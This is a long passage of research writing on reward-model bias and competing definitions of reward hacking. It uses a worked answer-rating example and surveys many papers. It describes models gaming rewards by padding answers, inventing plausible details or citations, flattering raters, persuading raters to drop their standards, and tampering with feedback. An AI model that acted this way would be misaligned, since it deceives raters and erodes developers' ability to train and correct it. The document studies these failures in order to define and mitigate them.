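The careless rater never notices the false claims, so a causal link has failed. The relaxed rater notices them but means something different by "quality". A search for relations that hold across raters could not tell these cases apart, because the influence of factuality disappears in both.

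A simple experiment could tell the careless rater from the relaxed one. If someone points out the false claims in the short answer, the careless rater will lower the rating to 1.22, while the relaxed rater will leave it at 1.30.

The difference matters for training because a careless rater and a disagreement about what makes an answer good need different remedies. A developer can give the careless rater a fact-checking tool or discard the ratings. Neither would resolve the disagreement, so the developer has to choose one standard or train separate reward models for people who want different things. Demir and colleagues face this kind of choice when they decide which requests should get the same answer for everyone, and they acknowledge that their labels contain "contestable normative claims".

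### When invariance removes part of quality

The padded answer in the worked example is the short answer with 60 words of filler. If Z is length and filler is how the length changes, invariance requires the same score for both:

r(short, 100 words) = r(padded, 160 words)

But the short answer has a quality of 0.72 and the padded one 0.45. An invariant reward model can't represent this difference. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, neither would score above the average, so training would not discourage the padding.

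That is still an improvement on the biased rater, who rates the padded answer slightly higher, at 1.25 to 1.22. With only 20 words of filler, though, invariance gives a worse result. The padded answer then has R = 0.67, a quality of 0.60 and a rating of 1.20, so the rater correctly prefers the short answer, while an invariant reward model scores the two equally.

The error that invariance introduces depends on how the length changes. If the editor had added enough relevant words to keep R at 0.8, quality would have stayed at 0.72 and invariance would have introduced no error. A developer who asks for invariance to "length" without saying how the length changes has not decided between these cases.

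*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) requires a similarly broad invariance. It treats changes in a response's length, or in how positive or negative its tone is, as shortcut operations that should leave the reward unchanged. But tone can be part of quality too, since a cheerful reply to someone whose dog has just died is worse for its tone.

Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect, which makes the drawback of invariance look even greater. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constant, and a constant reward is useless.

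Definitions can create exceptions to this result. Adding filler changes both an answer's length and its share of relevant words, but their product, the number of relevant words, stays at 80. A reward based on that number is therefore invariant to filler, even though it is computed from two variables that filler affects. In causal models generally, such exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, but here the definition of R guarantees it. The reward could still favour answers with more relevant words, but it could not penalise filler.

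### Conditional penalties and better attributes

Defenders of invariance can reply that a reward model should ignore length only when comparing equally good answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) states a similar aim, that length should not affect the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct solutions averaging 171 words, wordier correct solutions averaging 477, and incorrect solutions. An older reward model scored the wordy solutions higher. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent that bias, scored them lower, and could score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. To correct both kinds of bias, they identified the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates wordy from concise correct solutions and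 removed it. This reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a correction to the reward. The correction estimates how scores vary with length, separately for correct and incorrect answers, and subtracts these trends. This removes the effect of length within each class and preserves the gap of 0.256 between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers.

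The reply works in these cases because mathematical correctness can be measured independently of anyone's taste for length. Preference labels provide no such measure, and the rater in the worked example chose the padded answer over the short one. A penalty that applies separately to chosen and rejected responses, like Wang and colleagues' conditional version, allows chosen responses to score higher, so it would not stop the reward model from learning this mistake. If the penalty applied separately at each level of quality, the short and padded answers would belong to different levels and the difference of 0.27 could remain, but the developer would already need a definition of quality to sort the answers.

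Correctness may also be only part of that definition. If all the extra words in a 477-word solution were filler, its R would be about 0.36, and it would score much lower on F × R than the concise solution. A reward model that treated the two as equal would ignore a real difference. It would be enough, and safer, to require that a wordy correct solution always score higher than an incorrect one.

The other half of the reply is to choose the attribute more carefully, for instance by demanding invariance to length only when the share of relevant words stays the same. This avoids the loss in the worked example. But the choice can't come from the concept of a spurious attribute alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls a feature spurious if, once we know the prompt and the other features on a list, it makes no difference to the average true reward. If the list contains F, R and length, and the true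 reward is quality, then length is spurious. If we list the number of relevant words, N, in place of R, the same definition of quality becomes

Q = F × N / L

For answers with F = 0.9 and N = 80, quality falls from 0.72 to 0.45 as length rises from 100 to 160 words. Length is no longer spurious because the description has changed, even though the answers and their quality are the same.

The reply therefore succeeds if the developer first specifies what quality consists of and what must stay fixed when length changes. Demir and colleagues show that applying invariance selectively can help, although imperfectly. In one experiment, they applied their invariance objectives only to the pairs labelled invariant and trained on the dependent pairs with the ordinary reward. AI judges' ratings of the answers to dependent prompts stayed close to their starting level, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered them.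 But in a test of yes-or-no decisions, differences between groups grew as much as under ordinary GRPO. The method that did best on invariant prompts also did worse than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that required treating groups differently.

Checking whether a correction has removed only the bias is also difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can fail to distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another attribute or one that goes too far, even if developers know the true reward of every response. To tell these apart, developers have to examine what a language model writes after training on the corrected reward. In one such test, a length penalty made a small Llama model's answers shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. None of 30 published attempts to correct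 such biases reported the evidence needed to rule out these failures.

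## Defining reward hacking when attributes are parts of quality

To tell whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it, developers need to know which ways of gaining reward count as reward hacking. Some definitions of reward hacking depend on what causes quality, and these work poorly for attributes that are parts of quality. Others are based on a comparison of two rewards, or on whether a change improves what the reward is supposed to track.

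People also use "reward hacking" to describe a model cheating on a task it was given, such as a coding agent that edits the tests it should pass. A model may do this even if its training never rewarded cheating. Training can also reward faults that involve no such cheating, such as flattery. The definitions below concern the reward that training optimises.

### Correlated with quality but not a cause of it

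Srivastava and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a reward model gives high scores because of attributes that are "correlated with, but do not cause, true response quality". Their examples are verbosity, formatting and sycophancy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* lists length, formatting cues and sycophantic agreement as "non-causal attributes". In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features", because they survive when training compresses complex preferences into a single number. They say models exploit these traits because the traits are easier to produce than better reasoning.

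We can turn this wording into the rule that a model hacks its reward when it gains reward through an attribute that correlates with quality but does not cause it. The rule correctly counts padding as reward hacking. Adding 60 words of filler to the short answer in the worked example raises its rating by 0.03 and lowers its quality by 0.27. Length may correlate with quality in the training data, but it does not cause quality.

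Correcting the short answer's false claims raises both its rating and its quality by 0.08. Factuality correlates with quality in most data, but if it is part of quality, it does not cause quality. Under the rule, the correction would then be in the same class as the padding, and a model that earned more reward by making fewer false claims would be reward hacking. Srivastava and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since factuality is their standard example of a causal attribute.

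Defining "quality" as the rating doesn't distinguish the correction from the padding, because factuality and length both cause the careful rater's ratings. Under that definition, neither change would be a hack.

Anyone who counts grounding as a kind of causation, as Wilson does, can keep the rule as it is. Still, it would be odd if developers had to settle a metaphysical dispute before they could call an accurate answer a real improvement.

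### Neither causing nor constituting

Srivastava and colleagues also describe spurious attributes as ones that do not intrinsically determine quality. An attribute can determine quality by causing it or by helping constitute it, so this wording suggests an amended rule under which a model hacks its reward when it gains reward through an attribute that does neither.

The amended rule does not count the correction as reward hacking. It also rightly keeps the word "causes", because some attributes improve a response without being part of its quality. For example, a model may get a sum right more often if it writes out its working first. The working causes the correct answer even if the user would be just as happy not to see it.

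The amendment also lets us decide whether formatting is a hack without first deciding whether it causes clarity or is part of it. Suppose clarity is part of quality, and a model breaks a long paragraph into numbered steps. The original rule would absurdly count the layout as a hack if it were part of the clarity, but not if it caused the clarity. The amended rule does not count it as a hack in either case.

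However, a model can exploit an attribute that is part of quality. Suppose a reward model scores answers by relevance alone, and the language model replaces all the filler in the short answer with details that are on topic but mostly invented. R rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and F falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the reward rises by 0.2 while quality falls from 0.72 to 0.60. This is reward hacking, but the amended rule doesn't count it as such because relevance is part of quality.

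The rule can also miss padding. The same definition of quality is F × N / L, where N is the number of relevant words and L is length. One could argue that length is therefore part of quality and that the rule permits the model to exploit it. Padding lowers quality under this definition, but the rule depends on which attribute the model used, not on how the change affected quality.

A better rule would therefore be that a model hacks its reward when it gains reward by a change that neither causes nor constitutes an improvement in quality. To apply this rule, we have to compare quality before and after the change. Once we have done that, it no longer matters whether the change caused the improvement or constituted it.

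### Comparing proxy reward with true reward

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition, and it makes exactly this kind of comparison. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward measures what the designers want. A policy is a way of choosing actions, which for a chatbot means a way of choosing responses. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

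J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In the worked example, let π always give the short answer and π′ always give the padded one. The proxy is the rating, and the true reward is quality. Switching from π to π′ raises the rating but lowers quality, so the rating is hackable with respect to quality. Switching from the short answer to the corrected one raises both, so comparing those two policies provides no evidence of hackability.

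Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is one point per clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will choose cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the others. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. The example is relevant to the amended rule because a clean attic is part of a clean house, so the robot with the attic-only proxy hacks its reward by providing one part of what the owner wants at the expense of the others.

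The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies include every way of choosing actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Two rewards can therefore rank individual responses identically and still be hackable. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good answer have true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and a rater gives them 0, 0.8 and 1. A model that always gives the middling answer gets an average rating of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.2, while one that gives the good and bad answers equally often averages 0.5 on both. The rater prefers the first model, although the second has the higher true reward.

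Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It is symmetrical, so a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward also counts as evidence of hackability, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

### A base policy as the threshold

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make two changes. They require the proxy to be reasonable, since nobody would call it hacking if a developer had rewarded the opposite of what they wanted. They also specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking.

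Both changes depend on a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. Write p and t for the proxy and true rewards of an action in a given situation, p̄ and t̄ for their averages under the base policy, and σ_p and σ_t for their standard deviations. The proxy counts as correlated if

E[ (p − p̄)/σ_p × (t − t̄)/σ_t ] = ρ, with ρ > 0

where the average E covers the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that training has optimised for such a proxy does worse than the base policy:

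J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed has self-driving cars block the slip roads onto the motorway, which keeps the motorway fast while other drivers wait indefinitely. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explained that the base policy can stand for the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

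Suppose a base model gives the short, padded and corrected answers equally often. The correlation between rating and quality is then about 0.36, and average quality is 0.66. Suppose also that the model can write up to 400 words but has only 80 relevant words on the topic. The highest rating, 2.20, goes to a true answer with 320 words of filler, whose quality is 0.20. If training led the model to this answer, that would be reward hacking. But if the model had 400 relevant words, the highest rating would go to a long answer with a quality of 1.0, and the same biased rater would do no harm. Whether the rating can be hacked therefore depends on what the model can write as well as on the rater.

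The threshold also fails to count some padding as hacking. A poor base model might write 100-word answers with 80 relevant words and 40% true claims, for a quality of 0.32. After training, its claims are all true, but its answers contain 140 words of filler alongside the 80 relevant words. Their quality is 0.36 and their rating 1.46. Without the filler, their quality would be 1.0 and their rating 1.40. The rater's bias has prevented most of the possible improvement, but no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because quality is above its starting point. The rewards are still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the filler raises the rating while lowering quality.

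Other researchers use different thresholds for related purposes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximizes it earns less than the highest possible true reward. The reward used to train the poor model clearly fits this definition. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the outcome of deploying an AI system with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, a mediocre answer about the last train could be harmful if the traveller would otherwise have looked at the timetable. Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point to measure the degree of harm, since a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse without causing a catastrophe.

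### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour because an institution is judging them. For example, a software company might favour applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Some applicants will then contribute more, and the company wants to know whether this makes them better engineers.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, answer with a causal model. Each applicant chooses the change that gives the best prediction after subtracting the cost of making it. If T is the target, here engineering skill, the improvement that the classifier encourages is

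I = E[T after people adapt] − E[T before]

The classifier encourages improvement if I is positive, and gaming otherwise. For example, extra contributions to projects count as improvement if contributing teaches people to program. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the prediction without raising skill.

For a chatbot, the rating is the prediction and quality is the target. Padding lowers quality by 0.27, so it is gaming, while correction raises it by 0.08, so it is improvement. The definition also covers harmless changes, because a change can be gaming when I = 0. For example, extending the short answer to 160 words with F and R unchanged raises the rating by 0.30 and leaves quality at 0.72. This is gaming, but it isn't hacking under a definition that requires the true reward to fall.

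Miller and colleagues also show why it is risky to classify a reward by the attributes it uses. In one of their examples, the classifier relies entirely on a feature that has no effect on the target, yet it encourages improvement because people can change that feature more easily together with a useful one than alone. Similarly, a reward for length could lead a model to write better answers if adding facts that users need were easier for the model than adding filler.

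Parts of this framework need rewording when the target is a defined quality. Miller and colleagues say that only changes to causal features can produce improvement, but changes to constituents can too. They also interpret earlier work's assumption that true quality is a function of people's features as the strongest possible causal model. Such a function could equally be a definition, as Q = F × R is. Their measure I is correct in both cases because it only compares the target before and after the change.

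Their main theorem is that designing classifiers that encourage improvement requires solving a hard problem of causal inference. For engineering skill, that includes finding out what makes people more skilled. A developer who has defined quality as F × R already knows that higher factuality improves an answer with some relevance. But the developer still needs experiments to learn how a model will respond to the reward, for instance whether it will check its facts or write longer answers.

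Causal vocabulary fits the field's standard cases better. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay their loans. Income may affect repayment, while education may only correlate with it because both depend on social background. Repaying a loan is separate from having an income, and people with high incomes sometimes default. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors after people adapt to it. Its income threshold is high enough to remove any doubt about repayment, and raising their income to that level makes applicants repay. A classifier that also uses spurious features may lead applicants to work on changes that don't affect repayment.

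### Five test cases and a correction

For the table below, quality consists of factuality, relevance and clarity, and the base model always gives the short answer. The padding and the correction are those of the worked example, and clarity stays the same except where the layout improves it. The other cases are:

- **Flattery.** The model opens with a five-word compliment that makes no claims, and the rater adds 0.10 for it.
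- **Clear formatting.** The model arranges the same words in numbered steps, which makes them easier to follow, and the rater likes the result.
- **Correct citations.** The short answer made ten claims, nine of them true. The model adds two correct citations, which amount to two more true claims in ten relevant words.
- **Changed standards.** The model persuades the careful rater that truth doesn't matter in this kind of answer, then gives the short answer again.

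| Change | Rating | Quality | Original causal rule | Amended rule | Proxy up, true reward down | Improvement or gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | +0.08 | +0.08 | Hack | No hack | No hack | Improvement |
| Padding | +0.03 | −0.27 | Hack | Hack, unless length is in the formula | Hack | Gaming |
| Flattery | +0.09 | −0.03 | Hack | Hack | Hack | Gaming |
| Clear formatting | Higher | Higher | Hack if layout is part of clarity | No hack | No hack | Improvement |
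| Correct citations | +0.08 | +0.03 | Hack | No hack | No hack | Improvement |
| Changed standards | +0.08 | 0 | Unclear | Unclear | No hack yet | Gaming |

The citations are another example of why the change matters more than the attribute. If the model had made up both citations, only nine of its twelve claims would be true, and quality would fall by 0.11. The careless rater, who believes every claim, would still raise the rating by 0.07. Comparing ratings with quality distinguishes made-up citations from real ones, which a rule about "citations" cannot do.

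The causal rules give no clear result when the rater's standards change, because the rules concern attributes of a response and the response is the same as before. The true reward has not fallen yet either. But the rater no longer objects to false claims, so the model can stop checking its facts without lowering its rating. If F then drops to 0.5, quality falls to 0.40 while the rating stays at 1.30, and comparing the rewards reveals a hack.

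### What belongs in the true reward

Definitions that compare rewards need a true reward, but they don't depend on whether factuality causes quality. What the true reward includes can reverse a result in the table. If pleasing the user is part of quality and the compliment adds 0.05 for it, quality rises by 0.02 overall, so the flattery is an improvement. If the compliment adds only 0.02, quality still falls, and the flattery is still a hack.

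This doesn't make all flattery acceptable. A kind word to a nervous beginner does little harm, but telling someone that a false belief is true also makes the response less factual. A definition of reward hacking can't be used to decide how much the user's pleasure should count against the falsehood, because that depends on what users need from a chatbot.

In experiments, researchers usually settle the matter by stipulation. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, count as reward hacking any behaviour that raises proxy reward while lowering true reward, and they describe the true reward as one "that we would be happy to optimize". They then write a true reward for each of three tasks:

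- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The proxy rewards following the hint, and the true reward always goes to the correct answer.
- In a test of sycophancy, simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true. The proxy rewards agreement if the user trusts AI uncritically, and the true reward applies the same sensible criteria to everyone.
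- In a word puzzle, the model must also criticise its own solution. The proxy comes from a grader that may mark the solution down after reading the criticism. The true reward averages the merit of the solution without commentary and a score for frank self-criticism.

The first true reward is uncontroversial. Someone could dispute the third, which gives candour half the weight, so that a correct solution with an evasive commentary may score no better than a wrong one with a frank commentary. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions for hacking from an optimised prompt, they told it which behaviour to remove, to avoid ambiguity about what was acceptable. The deletions lowered proxy reward and raised true reward.

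Laidlaw and colleagues had no such stipulated standard for their RLHF experiment. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty for drifting from the base policy, training lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best settings of their penalty, it reached 16.94. These figures are good evidence about divergence from the larger model's scores. But the researchers did not train a model on the "true" reward for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that reward too. They must have had some further standard in mind to recognise this as hacking.

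One response is to avoid committing to a single true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the model to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards scores it lowest. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Someone still has to choose the correlation, but two developers who disagree about flattery could both accept the resulting model if both of their standards have that correlation with the proxy.

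Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take another approach, learning a correction to the proxy from people's preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy. In the worked example, the right correction to the rating would be −0.005 × L. But the method treats preferences as evidence of the true reward, so it would learn no correction if the length-biased rater supplied them.

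Defining hacking by what developers intended still requires a standard of what is desirable. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes it as pursuing an "unexpected and undesirable strategy" that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. "Unexpected" seems too narrow, since developers have known about padding for years and it is still a hack. The important word is "undesirable", which requires that standard. Miller and colleagues similarly acknowledge that "gaming", one of their own terms, often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

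### When the rater's standards change

Persuading the careful rater that truth doesn't matter raises the short answer's rating by 0.08, the same amount as correcting its false claims. If quality is whatever raters approve of at the time, this persuasion also raises quality by 0.08. The rating then constitutes quality rather than being evidence of it, so the proxy and the true reward are the same quantity. No policy can raise one while lowering the other, which makes reward hacking impossible by definition.

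The natural reply is to fix the standard in advance and judge every response by it. The rater's original standard gives the short answer 0.72 for quality before and after the persuasion, so the model has gained reward without improving anything. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal way to state this reply and examine its costs. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences and beliefs, and let the reward r_θ depend on it. An AI system's total reward over H steps can then use different states of mind:

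- real-time reward, Σ r_θₜ(step t), judges each step by the person's state of mind at that step
- final reward, Σ r_θ_H(step t), judges every step by the state of mind at the end
- initial reward, Σ r_θ₀(step t), judges every step by the state of mind at the start
- privileged reward, Σ r_θ*(step t), judges every step by a state of mind that the designer considers correct

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. Over three or more steps, real-time reward favours converting him. Final reward favours it even over a single step, because only the believer's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, since annotators judge a response after reading it. Training may therefore teach a model to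 win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a believer, it favours keeping him a believer, even if he later stops believing. In the worked example, suppose the first rater initially judged by relevance alone. With that standard fixed, correcting the short answer would never count as an improvement, even after the rater had learned why accuracy matters. Initial reward can also fail to prevent influence. Derek, another character in the paper, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. His initial preferences favour pushing him into it and keeping him there.

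Privileged reward avoids these results if the designer chooses the right standard, but that choice is a moral one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who dislikes a subject until a good teacher changes his mind. They also consider allowing only influence that leaves the person no worse off by any standard they might come to hold. This restriction is safe but can leave inaction as the only option.

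A fixed definition of quality, such as F × R, works like a privileged standard. It stops a model from improving its "quality" by persuading the rater, but any mistake in the definition remains until someone revises it. Developers can have good reasons to revise it, such as finding that users need completeness too. They need a way to tell such a revision from one that the model brought about because the new definition was easier to satisfy.

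*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reward tampering from gaming. In reward tampering, an AI system inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The system might rewrite the program that computes the reward, interfere with the feedback that trains it, or corrupt the information that the program receives. A system that exploits a flaw in the reward without changing this process is gaming. Padding is gaming in this sense, since it doesn't change the rater or the rater's standards.

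Changing the rater's standards looks like tampering with feedback. Everitt and colleagues give a more precise account, in which tampering makes some of the conditions fail under which users hope the implemented reward will come to match the intended one. A model that talks raters out of caring about truth has therefore tampered with its reward if developers were relying on raters to care. But if developers expect raters to learn from good explanations, a model can explain clearly why accuracy matters without tampering.

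Flattery is harder to classify as gaming or tampering. A compliment may earn points from a rater whose standards include politeness, or it may put the rater in a mood to overlook mistakes. Everitt and colleagues count a hypothetical social media algorithm that manipulates users' emotions to collect more "likes" as tampering. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider its boundary with gaming somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too. With either kind, one can identify a hack from the rewards if the true reward falls.

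Causal diagrams are useful for this problem whether factuality causes quality or is part of it, because a rater's preferences are distinct from the responses that affect them. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw a path from a system's behaviour to the person's preferences and from there to the feedback. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the preferences. One remedy penalises any change in preferences relative to what would have happened without the system, but this also encourages the system to prevent people from developing new interests. Another, a path-specific objective, calculates the reward as if the system's behaviour had no effect on the person's preferences. A model trained this way would get no extra reward for persuading the rater that truth doesn't matter, although its answers might still have that effect by accident.
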